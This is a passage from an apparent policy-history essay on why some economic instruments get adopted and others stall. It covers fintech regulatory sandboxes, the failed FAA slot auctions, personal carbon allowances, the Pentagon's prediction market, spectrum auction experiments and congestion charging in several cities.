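Some regulators think customers should not carry the risk of a firm's experiment. Felix Hufeld, the head of Germany's financial regulator, said in 2017 that there would be "no little buckets and spades" for German fintech firms, because the same rules should apply to everyone. When the American consumer finance regulator proposed its own sandbox, 21 state attorneys general opposed it. The FCA replies that customers can still use the financial ombudsman and the national compensation scheme where these cover the product, and that every test in the first two cohorts kept to its standard safeguards. But where the FCA has waived a rule, the compensation scheme pays only if the firm has broken the general law, and customers may find it harder to sue.

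Some evidence supports the charge of favouritism. Admitted firms get free expert help and faster authorisation, and if Cornelli and colleagues are right, investors treat admission as a mark of quality. The FCA publishes its criteria and participants' names, and maintains it does not pick winners. But somebody must judge whether a product is "genuinely innovative", and a firm that narrowly misses out has to compete with one that gets in.

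A third complaint is that sandboxes produce more publicity than learning. The government's own account describes the overall result as a Britain more attractive to fintech start-ups and mentions no rule that changed. The FCA's key statistics also present the 50 and 15 percent figures as the finding of an independent study and omit the doubts about cause. But the FCA did learn some things from the tests, including how often banks refuse accounts to new payment firms, and it has turned some of its informal steers on automated financial advice into general guidance.

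Few firms have taken part, even though the FCA regulates tens of thousands. The FCA (2026) released these figures in response to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| Year to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
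| Year to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA accepted far fewer firms into its sandbox after it replaced fixed application rounds with year-round applications. According to King, in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*, the change was meant to make the sandbox more useful to firms. The FCA now gives priority to firms that can apply for authorisation within three months, according to *Theme 4*, its page of results for 2025–26. It most often rejected applicants because they did not need the support or their product was no longer new. Its advice service reaches more firms than the sandbox and had accepted 735 by the end of 2023.

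### Why it spread so quickly

The main reason is probably legal. Every tool the FCA used in the sandbox came from powers it already had, and it set aside the options that needed legislation until it had more evidence. It modelled its restricted licence on one it already offered to new banks. No committee like those in Congress could therefore block the idea for years.

The sandbox also threatened nobody's income. Pollution trading would have shifted costs between coal regions, and auctions would have made firms pay for licences they had been getting free. A sandbox leaves the ordinary rules in place for everyone outside it, and for participants once they leave. Established banks could join, and about half of the tests were partnerships between a start-up and a larger firm. A regulator could start with a small team and a few dozen firms, without the new measurement system that the acid rain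 programme needed, and close the scheme if it went badly.

Few of the seven factors were present in 2015. Sandboxes had no advocacy coalition or earlier scholarly literature behind them, and the first year of the FCA's sandbox served as the pilot. But the government wanted fintech firms, and the regulator had the power to act. The features that made sandboxes easy to adopt also limited what they could change.

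## Proposals that failed or stalled

In 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, tried to auction airport landing slots under a plan that closely resembled the spectrum auctions. It relied on existing powers, as the British regulator did with its sandbox, but a court stopped it. Two other proposals that failed in the same decade also resembled successful instruments. A British scheme to give every adult a tradable carbon allowance applied cap-and-trade to people. A Pentagon project to let traders bet on political events was, like the sandbox, a small trial that an agency could start without new legislation.

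### Landing slots in New York

An airport slot is permission to land or take off at a particular time. In 1968 the FAA capped hourly flights at five crowded airports, including LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark, and committees of airlines divided up the slots. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, the committees could no longer agree. The FAA proposed auctioning slots in 1980 but dropped the idea five years later because it would have needed a new law to collect and spend the proceeds, according to the Government Accountability Office's opinion *Federal Aviation Administration—Authority to Auction Airport Arrival and Departure Slots* (2008). Instead, most airlines kept the slots they had and could sell them to one another.

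Airlines seldom sold their slots. *Market-Based Alternatives for Managing Congestion at New York's LaGuardia Airport* (Ball, Ausubel and colleagues, 2007) explains that an airline is reluctant to sell a slot to a rival that will use it to compete, so most sales took place when the owner was in financial trouble. In 2000 Congress ordered the FAA to end the caps by 2007 and immediately exempted small regional jets and new airlines. Delays at LaGuardia rose sharply. On one day, 376 flights to 73 airports ran late because their aircraft had passed through LaGuardia. The FAA restored a cap and distributed the remaining exemptions by lottery.

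In October 2004 the government hired Ball and other university researchers to work out better methods. They ran two simulations with staff from airlines, government and the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which operates the airports. In the first, airline teams planned 1,428 daily flights at LaGuardia on the assumption that it had no slots. They then had to pay a fee that varied by the hour. Fees of up to $800 reduced the total to 1,310, and fees of up to $1,200 to 1,292. Some flights moved to cheaper hours and created new peaks there.

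The second simulation, in February 2005, was a mock auction of five-year slots among six invented airlines. The auctioneer named a slot price for each quarter-hour, and each airline said how many slots it wanted at that price. If the airlines together wanted more than the eight slots available in a quarter-hour, the price for that quarter-hour rose in the next round. An airline could also bid for a package of slots that it would win in full or not at all, an option the FCC's original auctions lacked.

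Ball and colleagues concluded from the exercise that an auction was feasible. Airline staff took part in both simulations, but almost every airline opposed the auctions when the FAA proposed them. Some of the designers had expected an auction to be "less open to legal challenge" because its process was transparent, according to the Smith School of Business' *Airport Slot Auctions* (2005).

The legal challenge arose because the FAA changed its mind about its own powers. In 2006 it said that it could not auction slots without a new law. The Transportation Department sent Congress a draft bill in February 2007, but the bill did not pass. In 2008 the FAA called its earlier analysis "overly simplistic" and announced that slots were its property and that it could lease them to the highest bidder. It planned to take back some of the airlines' slots and auction them.

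The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, told White House officials that the auction plan "confiscates slots" in its briefing *Congestion Management Rule for LaGuardia Airport* (2008). WilmerHale, the law firm that represented the airlines, wrote in *Airline Slot Auction Rules and Related Litigation Head Toward Termination* that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on airport facilities in the belief that they could keep their schedules. Passenger groups feared higher fares, and small towns feared losing their flights to New York. The Port Authority vowed to turn away flights that used auctioned slots, according to The Bond Buyer's *N.Y.-N.J. Port Agency Vows to Block Auctioned Flight Slots Allocated by FAA*.

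On 30 September 2008 GAO advised that an airport slot was a licence and not property, and that Congress had barred the FAA from charging new fees. The FAA's lawyers worried that going ahead with the auctions could break the law against spending money Congress had not approved, which carries criminal penalties for wilful violations. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2009) found that the transportation secretary had asked whether the lawyers' refusal to defer to the department was insubordination. A Justice Department lawyer gave a reassuring opinion by telephone on 3 October, and the FAA signed the rules the same day. It planned to auction up to 66 slots in January 2009, just before President Bush left office. On 8 December a federal appeals court suspended the auctions (D.C. Circuit, *Order Granting Motions to Stay*, 2008). Congress then banned slot auctions for the rest of the financial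 year, and the new administration withdrew the rules in October 2009. All six sets of comments on the withdrawal of the Kennedy and Newark rule supported it, according to the FAA's *Congestion Management Rule for John F. Kennedy International Airport* (2009).

The FCC had waited for a law, and that law spared existing licence holders and gave the proceeds to the treasury. The FAA wanted to take slots from the airlines that held them and keep the proceeds in an account outside the annual budget process, so the airlines would have lost out and the budget committees would have gained nothing. An alternative plan for LaGuardia would have paid the proceeds to the airline that lost the slot, but it would have taken more slots, and the trade association opposed that plan too.

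Defenders of slot auctions can fairly say that nobody rejected them on their merits, since GAO expressly declined to judge whether they would work. *The use of auctions for allocating airport access rights* (Ball, Berardino and Hansen, 2018) still found a strong case for them. Scarce slots should encourage larger aircraft, yet Ball and colleagues had earlier estimated that large jets at LaGuardia averaged 145 seats, compared with 157 on otherwise similar routes elsewhere. But the legal objection was substantive, because it concerned whether an agency may raise and spend money without Congress's consent.

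Other governments have tried or considered auctioning airport slots. China held its first slot auction in December 2015, partly to give small private airlines a better chance. The four largest airlines and their affiliates won all nine slots, according to Airwise's *State-Owned Carriers Sweep China Airport Slot Auction* (2015). Britain's Department for Transport has consulted on auctioning new slots, which would take no slots from existing holders.

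### A carbon budget for every adult

Personal carbon trading would have given each adult in Britain an equal, free allowance for the emissions from their own energy use. The allowance would be held in an account that people drew on when buying petrol or paying a gas or electricity bill, and the government would reduce it over time. If the allowance were four tons a year and a ton traded at £25, a pensioner without a car who emitted three tons could sell one for £25, while a long-distance commuter who emitted six would have to buy two for £50. The scheme could have covered more than 40 percent of national carbon emissions, according to *Personal carbon trading*, a review of the research.

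David Miliband, the environment secretary, promoted the idea in 2006, and his department, Defra, commissioned studies of it. Defra's *Personal Carbon Trading* (2008), by two consultancies, examined whether the public would accept it. In May 2008 Defra announced that the idea had potential but was "essentially ahead of its time", and ended its research programme (Defra 2008). The researchers estimated that the scheme would cost between £700 million and £2 billion to set up and up to £2 billion a year to run, according to edie, an environmental news service. Spread over roughly 50 million adults, the upper running cost is about £40 each a year, more than the pensioner in the example earns by selling a ton. Many people thought the scheme inconvenient and complicated, and doubted that it would achieve much.

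The theory was the same as for sulphur dioxide trading, but the administration would have been on a much larger scale. The sulphur and European carbon markets tracked thousands of plants, whereas Britain would have needed an account for every adult. Free allowances also won less support than they had in America. American utilities knew how many they would get and lobbied for more, but in Britain everyone would have received an equal share, so nobody had reason to lobby for a larger one. The likely winners, people with small homes and no car, had no organisation to represent them.

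Supporters reply that Defra found no insurmountable technical obstacle and gave up too soon. The review contrasts the government's conclusion with later research on public acceptance, and one British survey study forecast that a majority could support the best-designed schemes. But answers about a hypothetical scheme are weak evidence, because respondents have not yet heard its opponents or paid for any emissions. A stronger objection is that Europe had already capped emissions from power stations, so a British household that used less electricity would mostly have freed allowances for another plant to use.

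### Betting on political events

A prediction market pays people for correct forecasts. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain government falls this year and nothing if it survives. If the contract trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30 percent. An analyst who thinks the chance is 50 percent can buy it and expect to gain 20 cents on average. If enough people who share that view buy, the price rises, and observers can see that traders now think the government is more likely to fall.

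In 2000 a National Science Foundation official persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, to fund work on prediction markets from 2001, according to *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* by Robin Hanson, an economist who worked on the resulting project. That project, the Policy Analysis Market, was to offer contracts on events in the Middle East. Late on 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it at a press conference. Wyden called the idea of "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" ridiculous and grotesque. By the next morning the Pentagon had agreed to drop the project (Mark 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). DARPA was already in trouble because Congress had moved earlier that year to scale back the agency's plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism,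 as Robert Looney recounts.

Hanson argued in *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003) that ordinary intelligence work involves paying unsavoury people, while a market merely collects what many people know. He later compared press reports and found that better-informed coverage was more favourable, a result that Econlib (2005) welcomed as hard data. But Hanson was judging the reception of his own project, and journalists who return to a subject after the scandal has passed may be those who already liked it. His argument also doesn't answer the moral objection, because a prediction market gathers private knowledge by letting the people who have it profit, and one of them could be planning the attack.

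Private event markets had more legal success. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, licensed Kalshi as an exchange in 2020. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the CFTC could not stop Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi then moved into sports, which brought it into conflict with states that license and tax gambling.

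The courts have disagreed about who regulates those contracts. In April 2026 one federal appeals court sided with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, 2026). In August another ruled for Nevada, holding that Kalshi's sports contracts were gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*, 2026). In September a third declined to shield Kalshi from regulators in Ohio and Tennessee (Law360, *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*). New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide. By early November that request was still pending, and Kalshi had lost in a fourth court (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog cheers appeals court losses for Kalshi*, 2026).

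The Trump administration strongly backs the industry, which dozens of states oppose, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). In October 2026 the CFTC proposed rules stating that contracts on sports, politics and culture fall under its "exclusive jurisdiction" (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). It also excluded state-licensed sportsbooks from its definition of a swap, a type of derivative (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). That may calm some established bookmakers, much as the 1993 exemption calmed broadcasters. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the law.

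No company backed the Pentagon's project, while the later markets have customers who trade billions of dollars. But most of those customers bet on sport, so the markets' legal progress is weak evidence of whether Congress would now accept a government market in political violence. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to curb bets on war and terrorism, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026).

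### The seven factors in the three failures

| Factor | Slot auctions, 2008 | Personal carbon allowances, 2008 | Policy Analysis Market, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the existing method | Yes, the delays of 2000 | No | No |
| Crisis | No | No | No, DARPA agreed to fund the research before September 2001 |
| Advocacy coalition | Weak, mostly researchers and officials | Weak | Weak, a few researchers |
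| Pilot | A mock auction only | No government trial | Cancelled before trading began |
| Academic framing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gains for established players or the treasury | No, airlines would lose slots | No, high public cost | No |
| Measurability | Yes, the FAA counts every flight | Possible, but expensive | Yes, for clearly defined events |

Academic backing does little to predict the result, since all three proposals had it and so did two of the three successes. None of the three proposals offered a gain to anyone already organised. The sandbox succeeded with few of the seven factors because it threatened nobody, whereas the airlines had a lot to lose and could pay for a lawsuit. The Policy Analysis Market had no organised opponents in industry, but it had so few supporters that one press conference ended it.

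### Failed or not yet

The idea of spectrum auctions dates from 1951 and took 42 years to become law, which is 56 percent of its life to 2026. Throughout that time, any observer could have listed it among the failures. The wait for pollution allowances, from 1968 to the law of 1990, is 38 percent of that idea's life, and the wait for sandboxes is about a tenth. These shares shrink every year as the instruments age, so the waiting times are more useful for comparison. The FAA first proposed slot auctions 46 years ago, so the wait for them is already longer than it was for spectrum auctions.

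A long wait is poor evidence that an idea is dead, but it is no evidence that the idea will succeed. Estimating the chances of a proposal that has waited 40 years also requires knowing how many others waited as long and never passed.

A stalled proposal is better described as delayed than failed if the original obstacle could go away and people are still working on it. Airport slot auctions meet both conditions. Congress could authorize them in one clause, a government could sell only new slots, and researchers and officials are still developing designs. The 2008 rule itself did fail.

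Personal carbon allowances look more like a failure. Defra said it might reconsider if the costs or the value of the carbon savings changed. Digital payments have since become routine and carbon prices have risen, yet Britain has not introduced the scheme. Governments can reach the same households without personal accounts by charging fuel suppliers, who pass the cost on in bills. Whether the Policy Analysis Market failed or stalled depends on what counts as the proposal. Trading on elections was delayed, but regulators still want to stop trading on wars and terrorist attacks.

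## Trials and opinion surveys

Economists who tested the spectrum auction in 1994 had an easier task than the designers of the mock slot auction. Congress had already ordered the FCC to start auctions within a year, so the tests only had to help officials choose a format.

### The auction in the laboratory

Kwerel, who drafted the FCC's proposal, first suggested selling the licences one after another, with an option to bid for the whole lot, as auctioneers do at estate sales. He recalls in the Technology Policy Institute's *Evan Kwerel on the Origins of Spectrum Auctions* (2022) that a simultaneous sale had seemed far too complex to arrange in a year. Milgrom and Wilson's multiple-round design changed his mind.

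Others said the auction could never work. Milgrom recalls in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) that he wanted to show the FCC a working version, but the client paying for the trips to Washington would not cover the cost. He hired a research assistant instead and gave Kwerel a disk with two linked spreadsheets, one for bidders and one for the auctioneer. A bidder who broke the rules got an error message.

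The spreadsheets showed that the auction could run, but not that the licences would go to the firms that valued them most. A laboratory can test this because the experimenter decides what each licence is worth to each participant. *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels* (Nadin, 2008) describes later tests at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Students were paid in proportion to their profits in the auction, and one made $303 in two hours. For example, a student who saw on the screen that a licence was worth $30 and won it for $22 made a profit of $8.

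The experimenter can then compare the total value the bidders achieved with the highest possible total. In the earlier example of Atlas, Beacon and Cedar, the sequential sale achieved $105 million of a possible $115 million, or 91 percent.

*Experiments Testing Multiobject Allocation Mechanisms* (1997) covers more than 130 laboratory auctions that varied in format and pattern of demand. In simple cases, meant only to check that a format worked, the simultaneous auction came close to the best possible result and beat the sequential one. In cases designed to strain the formats, a combinatorial auction, which lets people bid for packages of licences, beat the simultaneous auction.

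*The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, explains why a firm might want to bid on licences as a package. Suppose a firm values two licences at $1 million each but at $3 million as a pair. It may bid $1.8 million for one in the hope of getting both, then fail to win the other and lose $800,000. A package bid, which wins both licences or neither, removes that risk. But several small bidders who could together outbid a large package bidder may each wait for the others to raise their offers. The FCC was worried about this and about the number of possible packages, so it chose the simultaneous auction without package bids.

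Shortly before the first sale, Charles Plott, a Caltech economist, also found through the tests that the bidding software was flawed. He and an undergraduate, Antonio Rangel, built a system that FCC staff could run by hand if the computers failed. In *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, Plott (1997) writes that laboratory experience also helped the FCC manage the first auctions and interpret the results.

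Reed Hundt, the FCC's chairman, had sent an aide to ask the staff which design was best and whether they could make it work. Kwerel answered the first question and Karen Wrege, a specialist the agency had brought in, answered the second. Hundt then committed staff and money, some of it for experiments. *An Insider's View of FCC Spectrum Auctions* concludes that the agency would not have adopted the format if government and academic economists had not convinced its leaders that it was better and practical. These accounts come mostly from people who can take credit for the result. Still, it seems clear that the theorists' explanation, the demonstration and the experiments each addressed a different doubt. In *Progress in Economics*, the philosophers of science Alexandrova and Northcott stress the role of experiments in a success usually considered a triumph for game theory.

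Laboratory evidence had less influence once the FCC had a familiar method. Kwerel had taken great care over the first auction because he expected the agency to keep repeating whatever succeeded. When he later pressed for package bidding, which had done better in the harder tests, he met strong resistance inside the agency. In 2004 the FCC asked two economists to test a package auction it had built. The design was too complicated for bidders, since even 12 licences can form 4,095 different packages. One of the economists, Jacob Goeree, devised a simpler version with a few fixed packages, which the FCC used for one block of frequencies in 2008.

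Laboratory experiments are good at revealing tricks that the rules allow. In the real auctions, some early bidders used the final digits of their bids to signal to each other, and others made sudden large bids or retaliated against rivals. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* quotes two experimental economists who say that such behaviour may have surprised the FCC but that experimenters had seen it many times in the laboratory. Experiments are much worse at predicting mistakes about value, because the experimenter tells each participant what a licence is worth. Student participants could not have gone bankrupt like the small firms that bid billions on credit in 1996. Experiments with willing students also cannot show whether voters or established firms will accept the instrument.

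### Vickrey's charge for crowded roads

Road pricing has had larger trials, with real drivers and votes. The economist William Vickrey proposed charging drivers electronically when he testified to a congressional committee in 1959, the year of Coase's article. Vickrey also devised the second-price auction that New Zealand used for its first spectrum sales.

Vickrey's argument starts from the delay that each driver causes. Suppose 2,000 cars use a road in the rush hour, the trip takes 30 minutes, and one more car slows everyone by 0.6 seconds. The extra driver counts the 30 minutes of the trip but ignores the 20 minutes that the other 2,000 drivers lose between them. If *n* is the number of cars, *t(n)* the time a trip takes and *v* the value of a minute, the right charge is

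*v* × *n* × *t′(n)*,

where *t′(n)* is the time that one more car adds to each trip. At 25 cents a minute, this comes to 0.25 × 2,000 × 0.01, or $5. Drivers who value the trip at less than its full cost will then travel at another time or by another route, or take the train.

The same arithmetic explains why drivers object. A driver who pays $5 and saves ten minutes worth $2.50 is $2.50 worse off. The charge benefits people as a whole only because the government now has the $5, and each driver has to trust the government to spend it well.

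### Hong Kong and Singapore

Singapore acted first. From June 1975, drivers had to buy a paper licence for S$3 a day to enter the city centre in the morning peak, unless they carried at least three passengers. Wardens checked windscreens for the licence. Total traffic entering the zone at those hours fell by about 45 percent, more than the government had aimed for. Officials had also expected evening rush-hour traffic to fall, but it hardly did. The government had a secure majority and held no referendum. It replaced the paper licences with electronic charging in 1998.

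Hong Kong tested the electronic version much earlier. Between 1983 and 1985 its government fitted about 2,500 vehicles with electronic plates that sensors under the road could read, though nobody paid a real charge. The system identified vehicles with better than 99 percent accuracy, but the public was hostile. Many people feared that the government would be able to track their movements, a sensitive matter while Britain and China were settling the colony's return to Chinese rule. Traffic had also eased after the government raised taxes on cars. Hong Kong dropped the plan, and in 1988 the public policy scholar Sandford Borins called electronic road pricing "an idea whose time may never come".

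The Hong Kong trial showed that the technology worked, but not whether the public would accept road charges. Drivers saw the cameras and the plates but got no faster journeys, because a trial without charges cannot reduce traffic.

### Stockholm

Stockholm ran a full-scale trial of a congestion charge. The Social Democrats' candidate for mayor had promised not to introduce one, but after the 2002 election the party needed the Green Party's support to govern, and the Greens demanded a trial. The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. On weekdays between 6.30 am and 6.30 pm, drivers paid 10, 15 or 20 kronor, depending on the hour, each time they crossed a line around the inner city, up to 60 kronor a day. The city had added bus services in August 2005, but these made little difference to car traffic that autumn, so most of the later drop in traffic was probably due to the charge.

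On 17 September, seven weeks after the charge ended, residents of the city voted on it. Excluding blank ballots, about 53 percent were in favour. Most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes were against. The national election on the same day brought in a centre-right government, which made the charge permanent from August 2007 and committed the revenue to roads.

Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *The Stockholm congestion charges*. Eliasson, a transport economist, had worked on the trial. The rounded figures below combine opinion polls with the referendum, so small differences between rows mean little.

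| Date | Traffic across the line, compared with 2005 | Support for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005, before the trial | Not applicable | 36% |
| Spring 2006, during the trial | Down 22% | 52% |
| September 2006, after the trial | Down 5–10% | 53% in the city's referendum |
| 2011, with a permanent charge | Down 20% | More than 70% |

Traffic rose when the charge ended and fell again when it returned, which is good evidence that the charge caused the changes. Fuel prices or a weak economy could have caused a single fall, but neither would have changed direction twice on those dates.

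### Votes without a trial

Edinburgh and Greater Manchester held referendums on congestion charges before introducing them. In February 2005 about 74 percent of Edinburgh's voters rejected a charge of £2 a day. In December 2008 about 79 percent of voters in Greater Manchester, including a majority in each of its ten boroughs, rejected a peak-hour charge of up to £5 a day, although the government had offered the region a transport package of nearly £3 billion if they accepted. London had charged drivers since 2003, but its example evidently did not persuade most voters in either place, which casts doubt on the idea that governments and voters learn easily from success elsewhere.

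Letting people try a charge before they vote on it does not always win their support. Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. In a vote in September 2014, after drivers had paid it for 20 months, 57 percent voted against it. Gothenburg had less congestion than Stockholm, so its drivers had less to gain. The city kept the charge because it needed the revenue for a rail tunnel and other projects.

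### New York

New York, where Vickrey taught at Columbia University, did not start charging drivers for its crowded streets until 2025. A plan by Mayor Michael Bloomberg died in the state Assembly in 2008 without a vote. In 2017, after frequent subway breakdowns had led the state to declare an emergency, Governor Andrew Cuomo called congestion pricing "an idea whose time has come". The legislature approved it in 2019, mainly to support $15 billion of borrowing for public transport. As with spectrum auctions, lawmakers acted because an existing service was breaking down and they needed money, after the economists' argument had failed to persuade them.

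Governor Kathy Hochul suspended New York's congestion charge in June 2024, weeks before drivers were due to start paying $15 a day, and revived it at $9 after the November elections. It began on 5 January 2025. Most cars pay once a day to enter Manhattan below 60th Street, and less at night. The transport authority reported that about 27 million fewer vehicles entered in the first year than it would have expected without the charge, or roughly 11 percent fewer.

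The Trump administration withdrew federal approval in February 2025, and the authority sued. In May a federal judge barred the administration from enforcing its decision while the case continued, and drivers were still paying on the first anniversary.

Siena College's statewide poll found 51 percent of voters opposed and 29 percent in favour in December 2024, a month before the charge began. Its polls in the following months showed a much smaller gap. This looks like the early part of Stockholm's curve, but the polls include many people who never drive into Manhattan and so have little experience of the charge.

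### Why support rises

One explanation is that people learn the benefits. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) questioned Stockholm residents before and after the trial. Afterwards, residents thought that congestion, pollution and parking had improved more than they had expected, and that their own costs had risen less than expected. If learning is the cause, support should survive the end of a trial, and in Stockholm it did.

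People may also get used to a charge. They find another route or a better hour, the payment becomes one of many, and the subject drops out of the news. If so, support should grow with time even when the benefits stay the same. Stockholm fits this too, since support rose from about half to more than 70 percent while the effect on traffic hardly changed. Support there may also have risen because the government had promised to spend the money on roads, as motorists' groups preferred.

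People may also simply prefer whatever arrangement already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) tests the rival explanations in Gothenburg, where support also rose after the charge began, and reports that status quo bias accounted for the change better than self-interest or unexpectedly large benefits. Stockholm's referendum is evidence that status quo bias can't be the whole explanation. The roads were free on polling day, so a voter who merely preferred things as they were should have voted no.

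A temporary trial can win consent if people change their minds by learning how a policy works, though a bad scheme will then lose support when they see it working badly. If people instead accept whatever exists, almost any scheme will gain support once it is permanent, regardless of its merits. The early rise in support in Stockholm looks more like learning and the later rise more like habit or acceptance, but surveys that did not follow the same people throughout can't separate these cleanly. Either way, polls taken before a policy exists, including those on AI rules, may understate the support it would have a few years later.

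### Where governments run trials

Governments tend to run trials where they expect success. Stockholm's centre is surrounded by water, so a small number of charging points could cover every road in, and most rush-hour commuters already used public transport. Suppose a congestion charge would work well in five of twenty cities, and only those five try it. Every trial would succeed, but it would be wrong to conclude that the charge would work well in the other fifteen.

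The FCC was selective in the same way. It began with ten national paging licences, which Kwerel describes as identical, and so avoided the regional combinations that had caused trouble in the harder experiments. That was sensible, but it made the first sale weak evidence about how more difficult sales would go.

Governments also choose who judges the result. Stockholm's government treated the city's vote as decisive, although many of the drivers who paid the charge lived in the suburbs. Manchester's leaders had agreed that their charge needed a majority in at least seven of the ten boroughs, which gave the suburbs a veto.

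### What officials and economists believed

Few policy staff in Washington understood the economists' case for pollution charges around 1980, according to the political scientist Steven Kelman, who interviewed congressional staff, environmentalists and industry lobbyists for *What Price Incentives?* (1981). Republican staff tended to support charges because they liked markets or wanted less government, and Democratic staff tended to oppose them for equally general reasons. Neither side said much about the economists' argument that charges achieve the same reduction in pollution at a lower cost.

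Interviews in one city at one time can't show what officials think now. But if politicians support an instrument because it sounds like their party's philosophy, they can abandon it when that association changes, even with no new evidence about how it works. House Republicans did something like this in 2009, when almost all of them voted against a carbon market that grew out of a Republican president's policy.

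Economists largely agreed that taxes on pollution were better than ceilings. When Kearl and colleagues surveyed American economists in the late 1970s, about four in five took this view, some with reservations. Alston, Kearl and Vaughan repeated the survey for their 1992 paper, adding tradable permits to the question, and 78 percent agreed. The revised question is a little muddled, since a cap-and-trade scheme has a ceiling too. Still, agreement hardly changed while trading went from a marginal experiment to national law, so professional consensus can't explain why Congress acted in 1990 and not ten years earlier.

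Economists' support for a policy has not guaranteed its quick adoption. In 2012 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum, which regularly polls prominent economists, asked whether more congestion charges on roads and for airport landing slots would make people better off on average if governments used the money to cut other taxes. Nearly all agreed and none disagreed. New York's congestion charge began 13 years later, and the United States has yet to auction a landing slot at a crowded airport. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists signed a public statement in favour of a carbon tax, but Congress has not passed one.

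## Comparisons across countries and cases

The Swedish cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg introduced similar congestion charges, but voters approved Stockholm's and rejected Gothenburg's. A history of these two cases cannot show which of the many differences between the cities mattered. Researchers have a better chance of finding out if they compare dozens of governments, and they can include governments that never adopted the instrument.

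### Where sandboxes exist

Markellos, Ennis and colleagues (2024) examined 199 regulatory sandboxes in 92 countries, in energy, telecommunications and health as well as finance. The United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom had a quarter of them, and the other 89 countries averaged fewer than two each. Adoption was strongly linked to a country's economic development and legal tradition, and sandboxes were extremely rare in developing countries. The data cover sandboxes identified through 2021, according to the Centre for Competition Policy's *Portal on regulatory sandboxes*.

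*Finance or Technology* (2025), a conference paper on fintech sandboxes, found that countries were more likely to have one if they had less corruption, more government services online, or a common law system, where judges' past decisions are a main source of law. A country's openness to foreign finance explained little.

Both studies therefore point to legal tradition, but the reason is unclear because the statistical link between common law and sandboxes fits two explanations. Common-law regulators may have more freedom to adjust their own rules, as the British regulator did. But many common-law countries also use English and once belonged to the British Empire, so their officials may find it easier to follow a British example.

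Raudla, Juuse and colleagues (2025), in *To sandbox or not to sandbox?*, avoided some of this difficulty by comparing three similar countries, the Baltic states, which are small neighbours inside the European Union. Lithuania adopted a fintech sandbox in 2018 and Latvia in 2021, but Estonia did not adopt one, although it is well known for its online public services. Raudla and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to policy entrepreneurs, the influence of other countries, and officials' views of what the law allowed and what their agencies could manage. These views can matter even when they are mistaken, because officials who believe the law forbids a sandbox will not propose one. With four explanations and only three countries, the comparison can't show whether any one explanation would have been enough on its own.

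### A search for necessary and sufficient conditions

Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis on medium-sized groups of cases to find combinations of conditions linked to an outcome, instead of average effects. In its simplest form, they code each condition as present or absent in each country, then check whether it is necessary or sufficient for adoption. A condition is necessary if all or nearly all adopters have it, and sufficient if all or nearly all countries that have it are adopters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of 30 countries have a large fintech industry, 11 have a sandbox, and seven have both. Then 64 percent of adopters have the industry, and 47 percent of the countries with the industry are adopters. Researchers commonly look for about 90 percent for necessity and 75 or 80 percent for sufficiency, so a large fintech industry would be neither necessary nor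 sufficient.

*Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) uses this method on 30 countries in the European Union and European Economic Area, of which 11 run a fintech sandbox. No condition came close to being necessary or sufficient for adopting one. Six of the 11 adopters matched countries without a sandbox on every condition measured. Those six must therefore have adopted because of something the study did not measure, such as a determined official, or by chance. Latvia and Lithuania were the only adopters to match each other on every condition.

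The countries without sandboxes were easier to explain. Some already helped new firms in other ways, such as through advice services, and others lacked the administrative conditions to support a sandbox. This suggests that an outsider can more easily identify countries that are unlikely to adopt a sandbox than those that will.

The result also depends on the count of 11, which uses a strict definition. *Choosing Not to Experiment* separates schemes that supervise live tests from advice services and legal exemptions that may also be called sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) listed 19 EU members, about 70 percent, with fintech sandboxes in 2024. Unless some have closed, at least eight of those schemes do not meet the stricter definition. Ahern's list even includes Estonia, the Baltic study's example of a country without a sandbox. Researchers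 who disagree about which countries adopted an instrument may also reach different conclusions about why.

None of these studies treats adoption as proof of merit. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) observes that sandboxes have spread very widely despite little evidence that they are good policy. Allen adds that studies of participating firms do not show how sandboxes have affected regulation in general or whether anyone else benefits from the innovations.

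### How carbon pricing spread

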